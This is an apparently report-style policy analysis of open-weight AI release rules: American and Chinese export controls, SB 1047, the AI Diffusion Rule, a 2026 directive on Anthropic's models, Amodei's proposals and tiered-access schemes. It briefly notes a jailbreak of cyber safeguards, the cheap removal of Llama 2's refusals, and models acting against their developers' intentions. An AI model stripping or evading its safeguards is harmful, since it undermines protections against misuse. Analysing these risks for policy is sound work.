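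Anyone with enough hardware can test whether K3 refuses dangerous requests or how well it writes code, and two governments have done so. The charge that Moonshot copied Fable is much harder to check, because most of the relevant records belong to Anthropic and Moonshot.

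## Rules written with each adversary in mind

No American rule has yet stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights, although several proposals could have done so. Some targeted anyone who might cause mass casualties, and others targeted China. The federal government's most detailed attempt to control weights cited both dangers but exempted open models.

| Measure | Adversary | Effect on open weights | Outcome |
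|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Both | None; it recommended monitoring | President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Anyone who might cause mass casualties | Developers responsible for foreseeable misuse | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| ENFORCE Act, 2024 | Mainly China | Power to restrict publication | Never passed |
| Senator Hawley's bill, January 2025 | China | Probably a ban on publishing American weights and downloading Chinese ones | Never passed |
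| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Both in its reasoning, states in its design | Exempt | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | All foreign nationals | None; it covered two closed models | Reversed within about three weeks |
| China's draft controls, October 2026 | No country named | Existing releases exempt, new ones unclear | Open for comment until 15 November |

### NTIA's single recommendation

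In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments. Many strongly supported open models, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) has separate chapters on public safety, which includes weapons, and on geopolitics. Its definition of a "dual-use" model, taken from Biden's executive order, fits public safety better than geopolitics. The definition's examples are models that make it much easier for non-experts to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. They do not include models that an army uses to translate news reports or schedule repairs.

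NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It chose monitoring, without distinguishing between terrorists and hostile states. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions yet nor ruled them out for the future. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* adds that the government should keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

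Under NTIA's monitoring plan, the government would collect evidence through research and, if necessary, compulsory audits. It would then evaluate the evidence against thresholds, and restrict access or take other measures if a model crossed one. NTIA left the thresholds for officials to work out later.

NTIA wanted officials to track, among other things, the capability lag between closed and open models. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January and open models are six months behind, the government has until about July to prepare. This warning is useful against terrorists, who depend on what others publish. It is less useful against China, because a Chinese company may have already reached the same ability in its own model.

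President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan moved closer to the third policy, promoting openness. Some of the monitoring continues, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models produce the sort of evidence NTIA asked for. However, the US government has no power to stop those companies from publishing their models.

### Laws against mass-casualty harm

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Its main purpose was to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition was the same whether a terrorist, a criminal or a state caused the harm.

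SB 1047 would have allowed developers to release a covered model, including its weights, unless there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have been responsible for modified copies, unless someone had retrained the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing Llama 2's refusals had cost $200, far below that threshold, so a developer planning to publish weights would have had to judge the risk on the assumption that users would strip out the safeguards.

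Lawmakers made some allowance for open models. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which is a form of the marginal risk test. This exclusion did not apply if the only other sources were models covered by the bill, so a company could not have defended a release with one of the advocates' main arguments, that a rival's equally large model gave the same answers.

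SB 1047 addressed hostile states mainly as potential thieves of models. It would have required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded hackers who often work for governments. The bill would not have stopped a company from publishing a model merely because China's military might find it useful.

Bengio and Russell, who had testified alongside Amodei in 2023, supported the bill. Meta opposed it, arguing that it would deter open releases by holding developers responsible for what others did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. For example, Evo, the DNA model that someone retrained on viral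 proteins, was far too small for SB 1047 to cover. But Newsom's objection is as much a reason to pass a wider law as to have no law.

Later laws have required less. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027; and a bill that Illinois legislators passed in May 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not stop them from publishing weights.

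The European Union's AI Act also regulates the most powerful general-purpose models without naming an adversary. Their developers must assess risks, carry out adversarial tests and report serious incidents, and the EU's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A company that publishes such a model therefore has duties under European law but none under American federal law.

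### Bills aimed at China

After the ChatBIT report, McCaul promoted the ENFORCE Act, which he and three colleagues from both parties had introduced in May 2024. Existing law made it hard for the Commerce Department to control exports of models that anyone could download. The bill would have removed some of these obstacles and let the department stop Americans from working with foreigners on AI systems that threatened national security.

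The ENFORCE Act would have given officials the power to restrict models, but would not itself have restricted any. Officials would have decided how to treat open weights. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but the full House did not vote on it before the Congress ended in January 2025.

The bill's sponsors wanted to keep American AI from China, but its provisional definition of a dangerous system closely followed Biden's order and included systems that would help non-experts make biological weapons. The sponsors were applying a test from the bioterrorism argument in a measure against a state. A model that helped amateurs with virology would have met the definition, but one that was useful to the PLA only for routine work might not have.

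Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. It would have prohibited Americans from exporting AI technology to China, importing it from China, doing AI research with Chinese institutions, or investing in Chinese AI companies. The penalties included up to 20 years in prison.

Hawley's bill, which Congress has not passed, set no threshold for model size or ability and had no clear exemption for open models. Anyone in China can download published weights, so posting them online would probably have counted as an export. Downloading DeepSeek's weights would probably have counted as an import, even for a researcher looking for flaws in them. The bill would have taken the appropriation and dependence arguments to their limit and cut American researchers off from the best Chinese models. It would have done little against terrorists,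 who could still have downloaded the same models from abroad.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created the first export control on the weights of general AI models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) summarises the rule.

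BIS added the weights to its list of controlled technologies under the code ECCN 4E091. A company would have had to ask the following questions about each model:

1. Did it take at least 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning? If not, the company needed no licence.
2. Has its developer published the weights? If so, nobody needed a licence.
3. Is it a closed model built on published weights? If so, the control applied only when the extra training was large.
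4. Is it weaker than the best open-weight model? If so, the company needed no licence.
5. Where is the recipient, and where is its parent company based? The company needed a licence for every country unless an exception applied.

The main exception was for companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, provided they kept the weights out of arms-embargoed countries and stored them securely. BIS would normally have refused a licence for anyone else, including companies in India and Poland as well as China.

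The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced on advanced chips made with American technology. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Gibson Dunn points out that few powerful closed models anywhere would have fallen outside the rule, but doubts that all foreign developers would have known about it or obeyed it.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS acknowledged no existing model met the conditions. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts the threshold at roughly twice the computing used for the most advanced models of the time. Some later models also fell below it. Training Kimi K2.5, for example, took only about one-seventeenth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered it even if Moonshot had kept it closed. Operations are easy to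 count, but the count becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to get more ability from the same computing power.

WilmerHale and Perkins Coie disagree about how much extra training would have brought a closed model based on published weights under export controls. WilmerHale gives a limit of 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25%. A company that added 2 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 10²⁶ would have needed a licence on WilmerHale's figures but not on Perkins Coie's. On either version, a company that adapted a large open model for its customers would usually have been free to export the result.

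Because of the fourth question, open releases could loosen the control on closed models. If the best open-weight model had been trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would normally have needed no licence. BIS reasoned that nobody who wanted to threaten American security would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. This is the advocates' argument about marginal risk, written into a regulation. A developer could therefore also free its competitors' closed models from control by releasing a stronger open-weight model.

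### The exemption for published weights

BIS exempted open weights partly for legal reasons. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that American export regulations do not cover "published" software and technology, meaning material that the public can get and share without restriction. BIS would have needed a new exception to this principle to control open weights. It might also have faced a First Amendment challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as speech in cases about exports of encryption software. It is uncertain whether that protection extends to a model's weights, which can be a file of trillions of numbers.

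BIS also gave a policy reason in the rule itself, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence currently outweighed the risks. NTIA had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier, and both agencies left room to judge later models differently.

An American company would have needed a licence to send a very powerful model's weights to a single customer in India, and BIS would probably have refused. Under the exemption, the same company could have published those weights for everyone, including the PLA, without one. Most companies with such a valuable model would have had commercial reasons not to publish it, but the rule did not require them to withhold it for security reasons.

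The exemption had another odd effect because it depended on the licence that came with the weights. WilmerHale notes that some open-weight models might not have counted as published. A developer that imposed no conditions would have kept the exemption, but one that limited who could pass on its weights, perhaps to keep them from a foreign military, might have lost it.

The rule cites both adversaries. It quotes intelligence officials on advanced military applications, and the Department of Homeland Security on the danger that AI could make weapons easier to develop for "both state and non-state actors". It also describes how a model trained on biological data might guide non-experts. But its controls sorted recipients by country and corporate ownership, which is suited to stopping a rival state. A terrorist in a partner country could not have applied for a copy of closed weights, and could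 have downloaded any open model. Against terrorists, the rule would have helped mainly by requiring secure storage, which would have made leaks of closed weights less likely.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formalise the withdrawal in a later notice. BIS also promised a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025).

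The administration complained that the Diffusion Rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status, but it did not criticise the exemption for open weights. The November 2026 rule on overseas computing revived one of the Diffusion Rule's aims, stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, but does not restrict model weights.

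### The June 2026 directive

The United States first enforced export controls on an AI model on 12 June 2026, when BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were closed-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who criticise the decision, report that the stated reason was a possible "jailbreak", a way to get around the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

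Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the directive required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign person access to the two models, even inside the United States. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled copies of a model's weights, but this directive treated use of a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

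Restricting access by nationality did not fit the stated problem very well, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American, and a foreign intelligence service can use an American's account. The restriction makes sense mainly if the worry is about foreign states or criminals who would not bother to get such an account. The worldwide shutdown also covered domestic attackers, but only because Anthropic had no way to apply the narrower order.

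The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and that the ban would lock out most of the engineers who build the models. That overstates the ban's reach, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens. But a laboratory that could not let many of its researchers use its best model would have had trouble fixing the weakness that prompted the order.

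Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence with very few conditions and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. The marketing plainly exploited the shutdown, but nobody can train such a model overnight, so the directive can have affected only when and how the models were announced.

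GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in AISI's cyber tests, so it was not an equal substitute for what Anthropic had withdrawn. But no government could switch it off, which gave foreign customers a reason to prefer it.

The Commerce Department had reversed the ban by the start of July. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the damage to trust will be hard to repair. They also report that the administration extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and they conclude that denying access speeds up the spread of Chinese alternatives. The shutdown is some evidence for this, but Chinese open models had already been gaining users for more than a year.

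Shortly before the directive, Amodei had endorsed mandatory testing of new models and a government power to block unsafe releases. Unlike the power BIS used in June, this one would apply before release and would not depend on the user's nationality. If it covered open-weight models, the government could use it to prevent the publication of weights, which cannot be undone.

### China's draft controls

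China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft revision of its catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists among them core technologies for large language models, AI agents, computing clusters and chip design, and AI that finds software flaws or writes malicious code.

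The proposed controls are strictest for technology close to the Chinese state. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, companies would be barred from exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, or of agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. "Important" large models would be in the restricted category. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also describes the leading models as a target.

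China's commerce ministry says the revision is routine and is not directed at any country. It cites the misuse of AI as one reason for it, particularly systems that can write and alter malicious software by themselves, which could threaten critical infrastructure. A Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times gives a more competitive reason, saying the catalogue stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. The draft would also ban the export of certain technologies for altering pathogens, whether or not they involve AI.

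China's proposed export controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this would let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors transfers of the technology itself. This approach is consistent with wanting foreign customers while keeping control of what Chinese companies have built. In June, by contrast, Washington treated access to a service as an export.

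The draft would not control weights that are already public, because it excludes technology in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. New releases are harder to classify, because publishing a restricted model puts it in the public domain at the same moment that foreigners first receive it. The ministry says exports of open-source AI could qualify for simpler procedures, including automatic licensing. That implies some exports would need a licence, whereas the American rule does not require one for publication.

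If Beijing grants such licences automatically, Chinese companies can go on publishing their best models, and the only change will be that the government knows about each release. If it does not, officials could hold back the strongest models without announcing a ban. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

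The final version is still pending, but since 16 October companies have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way.

The draft might also require a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers, though the same customer could use it through the developer's service without one. A bank or ministry that wanted to keep its data away from Chinese servers would then have to rely on models whose weights were already public. The exclusion for services would therefore leave such a customer more exposed to the risks behind the dependence argument.

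## Whether the two adversaries call for different release policies

Lawmakers and officials have usually aimed a rule at one adversary and mentioned the other in passing. Dario Amodei separated the two more clearly in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, in which he denied that the company wanted to ban open weights. He described two dangers to explain why a ban would not help, and proposed different measures against each.

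### Amodei's two dangers

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether that government's models are open. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the PLA, for its drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. Rules about publishing weights would have no effect on such a model.

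His secondary worry is that someone will misuse a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that a model will have serious alignment problems, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. He thinks that open weights may make these dangers worse, for the reasons critics have given since 2023, but that Chinese weights are no more dangerous in this respect than others. He sees no use in banning American businesses from running Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

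Against hostile states, he wants Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to deter industrial-scale distillation. His case for chip controls depends on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. China makes few advanced chips, so he concludes that it can't build better models than America's without American chips. Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of an existing one, partly offsets this shortage because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

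Chinese developers have described the shortage in similar terms. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. His estimate is close to what a simple calculation gives. If the computing power behind the best models grew fourfold a year (an illustrative rate), a country with a twentieth as much would reach each level about 2.2 years late. Yet the measured lag of Chinese open models is only a few months. Distillation, more efficient training methods, and American chips that Chinese companies have smuggled or rented may each explain part of the difference, but it is unclear how much each contributes.

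To prevent misuse, Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He agrees with much of the July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, but not with its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology broad access would help attackers more, because a capable model might help an attacker much sooner than defences could be built. He wants tests to settle such questions.

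A rule that tests open and closed models alike would still affect them differently. Meta cleared Muse Spark for launch as a closed model because its filters worked and attackers did not have the weights. Testers of an open model have to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards. Amodei doesn't say in the post what should happen to a model that fails, but he had already endorsed a government power to block unsafe releases. With such a power in force, the developer of a failing closed model could add filters and try again, while the developer of an open one would have to retrain it or keep it private. Amodei can therefore oppose a ban on open weights as a category and still favour a rule that would stop companies from publishing some of the most capable ones. (He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one possible way to make open models safer.)

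Amodei's claim that openness is irrelevant to the danger from states applies to Chinese models but not to American ones. If an American company released the weights of a model well ahead of China's best, Chinese laboratories would get the whole model, which is much more than they could learn by distilling its answers. Anyone who wants to stop distillation for his reasons should also want that company to keep its weights private. He doesn't draw this conclusion, perhaps because the best open models were Chinese by then.

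Even for Chinese models, "irrelevant" is too strong. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models for free and Chinese chipmakers can tune their chips to them.

### His critics' replies

Critics say chip controls mainly help China's own chip industry grow (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). Evidence from November supports both sides. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own chips. He also thought China was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Liang has said it takes four Huawei chips to match one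 of Nvidia's, and that China can't yet make enough of them.

Just Security grants that export controls may buy time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and the communities that adapt them have spread innovation worldwide. Buying time may be enough for Amodei, who believes AI is already overtaking people in one field after another. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry about what a stronger Chinese chip industry could do in ten years.

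The Decoder also reports the objection that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. That is true, and Amodei objects only to industrial-scale distillation backed by an authoritarian state. But a start-up that trains a small model on a larger one's answers uses the same method as a Chinese laboratory, so officials would have to tell them apart by scale, concealment and ownership.

David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The fear is regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would protect most small developers, but not a company such as Reflection if it built a model near the frontier. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models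 even though he admits it would have shielded American AI companies from competition, which is some evidence that he is sincere about the other measures.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access to open models won't keep sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. This is a good objection to restrictions aimed at China, but a weak one when the target is novices, who are unsophisticated by definition. The firm wants rules to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone, a position close to Amodei's.

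### What each measure would do

Amodei's proposals are only some of the measures under discussion. The table compares nine by their effect on each adversary.

| Measure | Effect on terrorists | Effect on a hostile state | Whom it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for release | Lose access to the most dangerous models, if all developers comply | Loses little, unless the threshold covers general ability | Mainly terrorists |
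| Filtering of training data | Have to supply the missing biology | Keeps nearly everything it wants | Terrorists |
| Delayed release | Have to wait while defences improve | Has to wait, unless it catches up first | Both, for a time |
| Nationality-based licences | Little, since an attacker may be a citizen | Has more trouble getting closed models | A state, weakly |
| Protection of weights from theft | Little, though they could use a stolen copy that leaked | Loses a quick way to match closed models | Mainly a state |
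| Chip controls | May have weaker Chinese models to download | Can train and run less AI | A state, and perhaps terrorists |
| Limits on distillation | May have weaker Chinese models to download | Has to do more of its own training | A state, and perhaps terrorists |
| Subsidies for American open models | Get another model to download | Gains if the model is better than its own | Neither |
| Bans on using Chinese models | Ignore the ban | Keeps its models but loses some customers | Neither |

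A threshold's effect depends on what it measures. SB 1047 and the AI Diffusion Rule both counted the operations used in training, which is a rough guide to general ability. That measure would catch a large model that was useful to an army but harmless in biology, and miss a small model that specialised in viruses. A test of how much a model helps novices with virology would catch the small model and miss the large one. Officials who set a single threshold are therefore choosing which adversary to focus on.

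Licences based on nationality can affect only closed models while export rules exempt published technology.

Withholding a model from China achieves little if China can steal it, so anyone who accepts the appropriation argument should want better security first. Better security also doesn't stop anyone from using models that developers have chosen to publish. China is worried about theft of its own models too. Cheung and Wang report that at commerce ministry meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, officials raised the idea of treating theft or leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

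Subsidies for American models and bans on Chinese ones hinder neither terrorists nor hostile states, because these policies serve other purposes, such as increasing American influence and reducing dependence on China. A subsidy could do harm if it paid for a model that was better than China's or that gave novices new help with biology. The government could avoid this by requiring companies that take its money to filter and test their models, though an attacker would choose a different model.

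Amodei argues that chip controls help indirectly against misuse, because they slow the training of models that American law can't reach. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) helps explain why the controls may also have the opposite effect. Chinese start-ups don't have enough chips to serve many customers and train their next models at the same time. Publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own hardware, so a shortage of chips is a reason to publish. Chip controls may therefore make Chinese models weaker but more likely to be open. Chinese companies also have other reasons to publish. A director at Zhipu said in 2025 that the company had to publish its models to enter the American market, where customers would not trust its online service. It is hard to say whether the controls help or hinder terrorists overall.

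Screening DNA orders is not in the table because it isn't a policy on models, but it would hinder terrorists without affecting what any company publishes or what China can do.

### Two models

The arguments about terrorists and hostile states can support opposite release decisions, as two hypothetical American models show. Model A is behind China's best model in general ability, but it gives novices real help towards building a biological weapon. Model B is ahead of China's best, but its developer left dangerous biology out of the training data and checked that retraining doesn't easily restore that knowledge.

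The bioterrorism argument implies that the developer should withhold Model A. If the model raised the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by 0.1 percentage points, its release would cause an expected 30,000 deaths a year. The appropriation argument gives no reason to withhold it, since China already has a better model for routine military work and plenty of trained virologists.

Model B would be of little use to an amateur who wanted to make a weapon, so the bioterrorism argument does not count against releasing it. But if Chinese laboratories needed eight months to match it, publication would save them that time, and the PLA could start using it the day it was released. Someone who accepts the appropriation argument would therefore keep it private. Advocates of American influence would want to publish it because of the same lead, since foreign developers are most likely to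 adopt an American model that is better than the Chinese ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism argument | Withhold | No objection to release |
| Appropriation argument | No objection to release | Withhold |
| When withholding becomes pointless | Anyone can download a model that is as useful to a novice | China has an equal model, public or private |
| How to make release acceptable | Remove the dangerous biology | Wait until China catches up |

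The developer has no reason to withhold either model once an equal one is public, but "equal" means something different for each. For Model A, the public model has to help a novice in biology as much and cost no more to run, and its other skills don't matter. For Model B, it has to match the general ability that an army or a Chinese AI company would want. If that public model still had its knowledge of biology, terrorists would already have something more useful than Model B.

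Keeping Model B private withholds nothing from the Chinese state if a Chinese laboratory has secretly trained an equally capable model or a spy has stolen Model B's weights. A secret Chinese equivalent of Model A would make no difference to terrorists, because they couldn't get it. American officials can therefore judge the release of Model A mostly by testing the models already online, but a sound decision about Model B may depend on intelligence they don't have.

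The reasons for withholding the two models also expire at different times. After eight months China has caught up with Model B, so its developer can publish it without giving China a capability it lacks. Delaying Model A by eight months avoids 20,000 expected deaths, but the risk still begins on release and lasts until defences improve. A fixed delay for all models would therefore be too short for Model A or too long for Model B.

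A government that took both arguments seriously could block a model's release if either argument applied to it. A and B would then both stay private, and companies could publish only models that are harmless in biology and no better than China's. If the government blocked a release only when both arguments applied, companies could publish both A and B.

Real models are rarely so distinct. General ability and skill in biology tend to rise together, so both arguments would usually apply to an unfiltered model ahead of China's best. Filtering may also work less well on stronger models, which can make better use of any documents a user supplies. Reflection's Beam resembles Model A in the case where equally capable models are already public, because it and several other open models do well on tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Model B has no close recent example, because American companies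 with models clearly ahead of China's keep them closed.

### A tiered scheme for every model

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a single policy for all advanced open-weight models. The better a developer showed that a model was safe, the more openly it could release the model. Government institutes such as Britain's AISI would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The developer would then make a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the model meets those thresholds.

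Özcan and colleagues describe several forms of access, which fit together roughly as follows.

| Access | Models | Who can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Most models, which stay below the risk threshold | Anyone |
| Verified | Models above the threshold with a clear scientific benefit | Approved researchers who keep them secure |
| Sandbox | Models that researchers need to study but should not hold | Nobody; researchers use the model in a controlled environment |
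| None | Models that no safeguard makes safe enough | Nobody |

They want common standards because one company's caution achieves little by itself. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because the model might be useful for weapons. That same month, DeepSeek published an update to R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks didn't measure danger, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as risky. But no outside body could find out before DeepSeek published it.

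Verified access follows the example of medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give personal data only to approved researchers. This is harder to do with model weights. Meta tried something similar with the first Llama, and the weights leaked within weeks. A single careless or dishonest researcher could leak a dangerous model, and the leak would be permanent. The sandbox is safer because nobody outside has a copy, though researchers can do less with the model.

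The scheme is a sensible response to terrorists but not to hostile states. Its tiers depend on the risk of misuse, so Model A would go to approved researchers or nobody, and Model B would probably be open to everyone, including the PLA. Özcan and colleagues mention rivalry between states only briefly. They thought the United States might adopt tiers of its own, encouraging open release up to some level of ability and protecting the most advanced models as national security assets. Under those tiers, Model A would be open and Model B would be private.

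A government could combine the schemes by requiring a model to pass both a safety test and a test of how far it is ahead of China's best, but it is unclear who would run the second. Özcan and colleagues want institutes in many countries to share standards, because people can download a model anywhere. Those countries have a common interest in finding out whether a model helps novices make weapons, but Singapore has no obvious reason to help decide whether an American model is too far ahead of China's to release. China, whose companies publish the strongest open models, would be helping to run a system designed partly to keep it behind.

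### China as a rival and a partner

Limits aimed at terrorists lose most of their benefit if one capable developer ignores them. If American companies held back Model A and a Chinese company published an equally capable model two months later, the delay would prevent 5,000 expected deaths. If the Chinese company also held back and no equivalent appeared for two years, the delay would prevent 60,000. People worried about bioterrorism therefore have a reason to seek Beijing's help, while those worried about appropriation see Beijing as a rival to outpace.

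Amodei accepts both. In the July Anthropic post, he writes that tests would have to be global to be effective, so "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the policy as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

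That combination is consistent. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons during their own arms race, because neither wanted more countries to have them. But the obvious thing for Beijing to ask for in return for restraint is access to chips, which is what Amodei most wants to deny it.

Under an agreement on open weights, each government would know at once if the other's companies had released a model, because a company can't publish one secretly. The government could then test the model, but the weights would already be out. To prevent a dangerous release, each side would have to trust the other's tests or let foreign experts examine unreleased models. Although these inspections would be meant to stop terrorists, the experts would also learn how good the rival's next model was, which each government would rather hide from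 the other.

Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Stanford, infers that officials have not yet seen an unacceptable risk in models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called to "encourage open source and openness" but also asked for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Many foreign observers took the call for openness as settling the matter, but Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to balance them.

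Webster considers several events that might change Beijing's mind. A revolt by dissidents using open models is an unlikely trigger, because the state already monitors anyone who tries to reach many people online. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model is a more plausible one, since it could endanger Chinese systems and damage the country's reputation, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. A demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. Even then, Beijing might let companies keep publishing their models but require them to filter the training data.

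Chinese officials may also believe they can safely wait. If leading Chinese open models are about six months behind American ones, any extraordinary danger should appear in America first, and Beijing could then block the next release. This reasoning works for a model that behaves unexpectedly, but less well for bioterrorism, because the American model would probably be closed and safeguarded. An amateur might be unable to misuse it, in which case the first attack would come after an open model had caught up. The early warning would have to come from American test results, which Beijing would need to see and believe.

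A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a different reason not to worry about publishing the largest Chinese models. Most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security with them, the engineer said, and the United States has stronger models anyway. This argument is fair for rival states but less convincing for terrorists, who don't need to serve millions of users and could rent enough hardware to run one copy.

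Some Chinese scholars want limits that resemble those in *Beyond the Binary*. Huang Li has called for a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Companies would only have to register basic, general-purpose open models.
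- Advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

Huang's proposal is close to what the bioterrorism argument requires, and an American who accepted that argument could support it. Chen's top tier is closer to a Chinese version of the appropriation argument, since it would keep valuable technology from foreigners whether or not it was dangerous. Neither proposal is law. The commerce ministry's draft export controls of October are the closest step to official action, and it is unclear how they would apply to new open models.

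Webster also gives a reason to doubt such forecasts. Observers who keep asking when Beijing will crack down may be assuming that its leaders think like cautious Western researchers. American political scientists spent years asking when China would become democratic, and one of Webster's professors suggested this might be like waiting for Godot.

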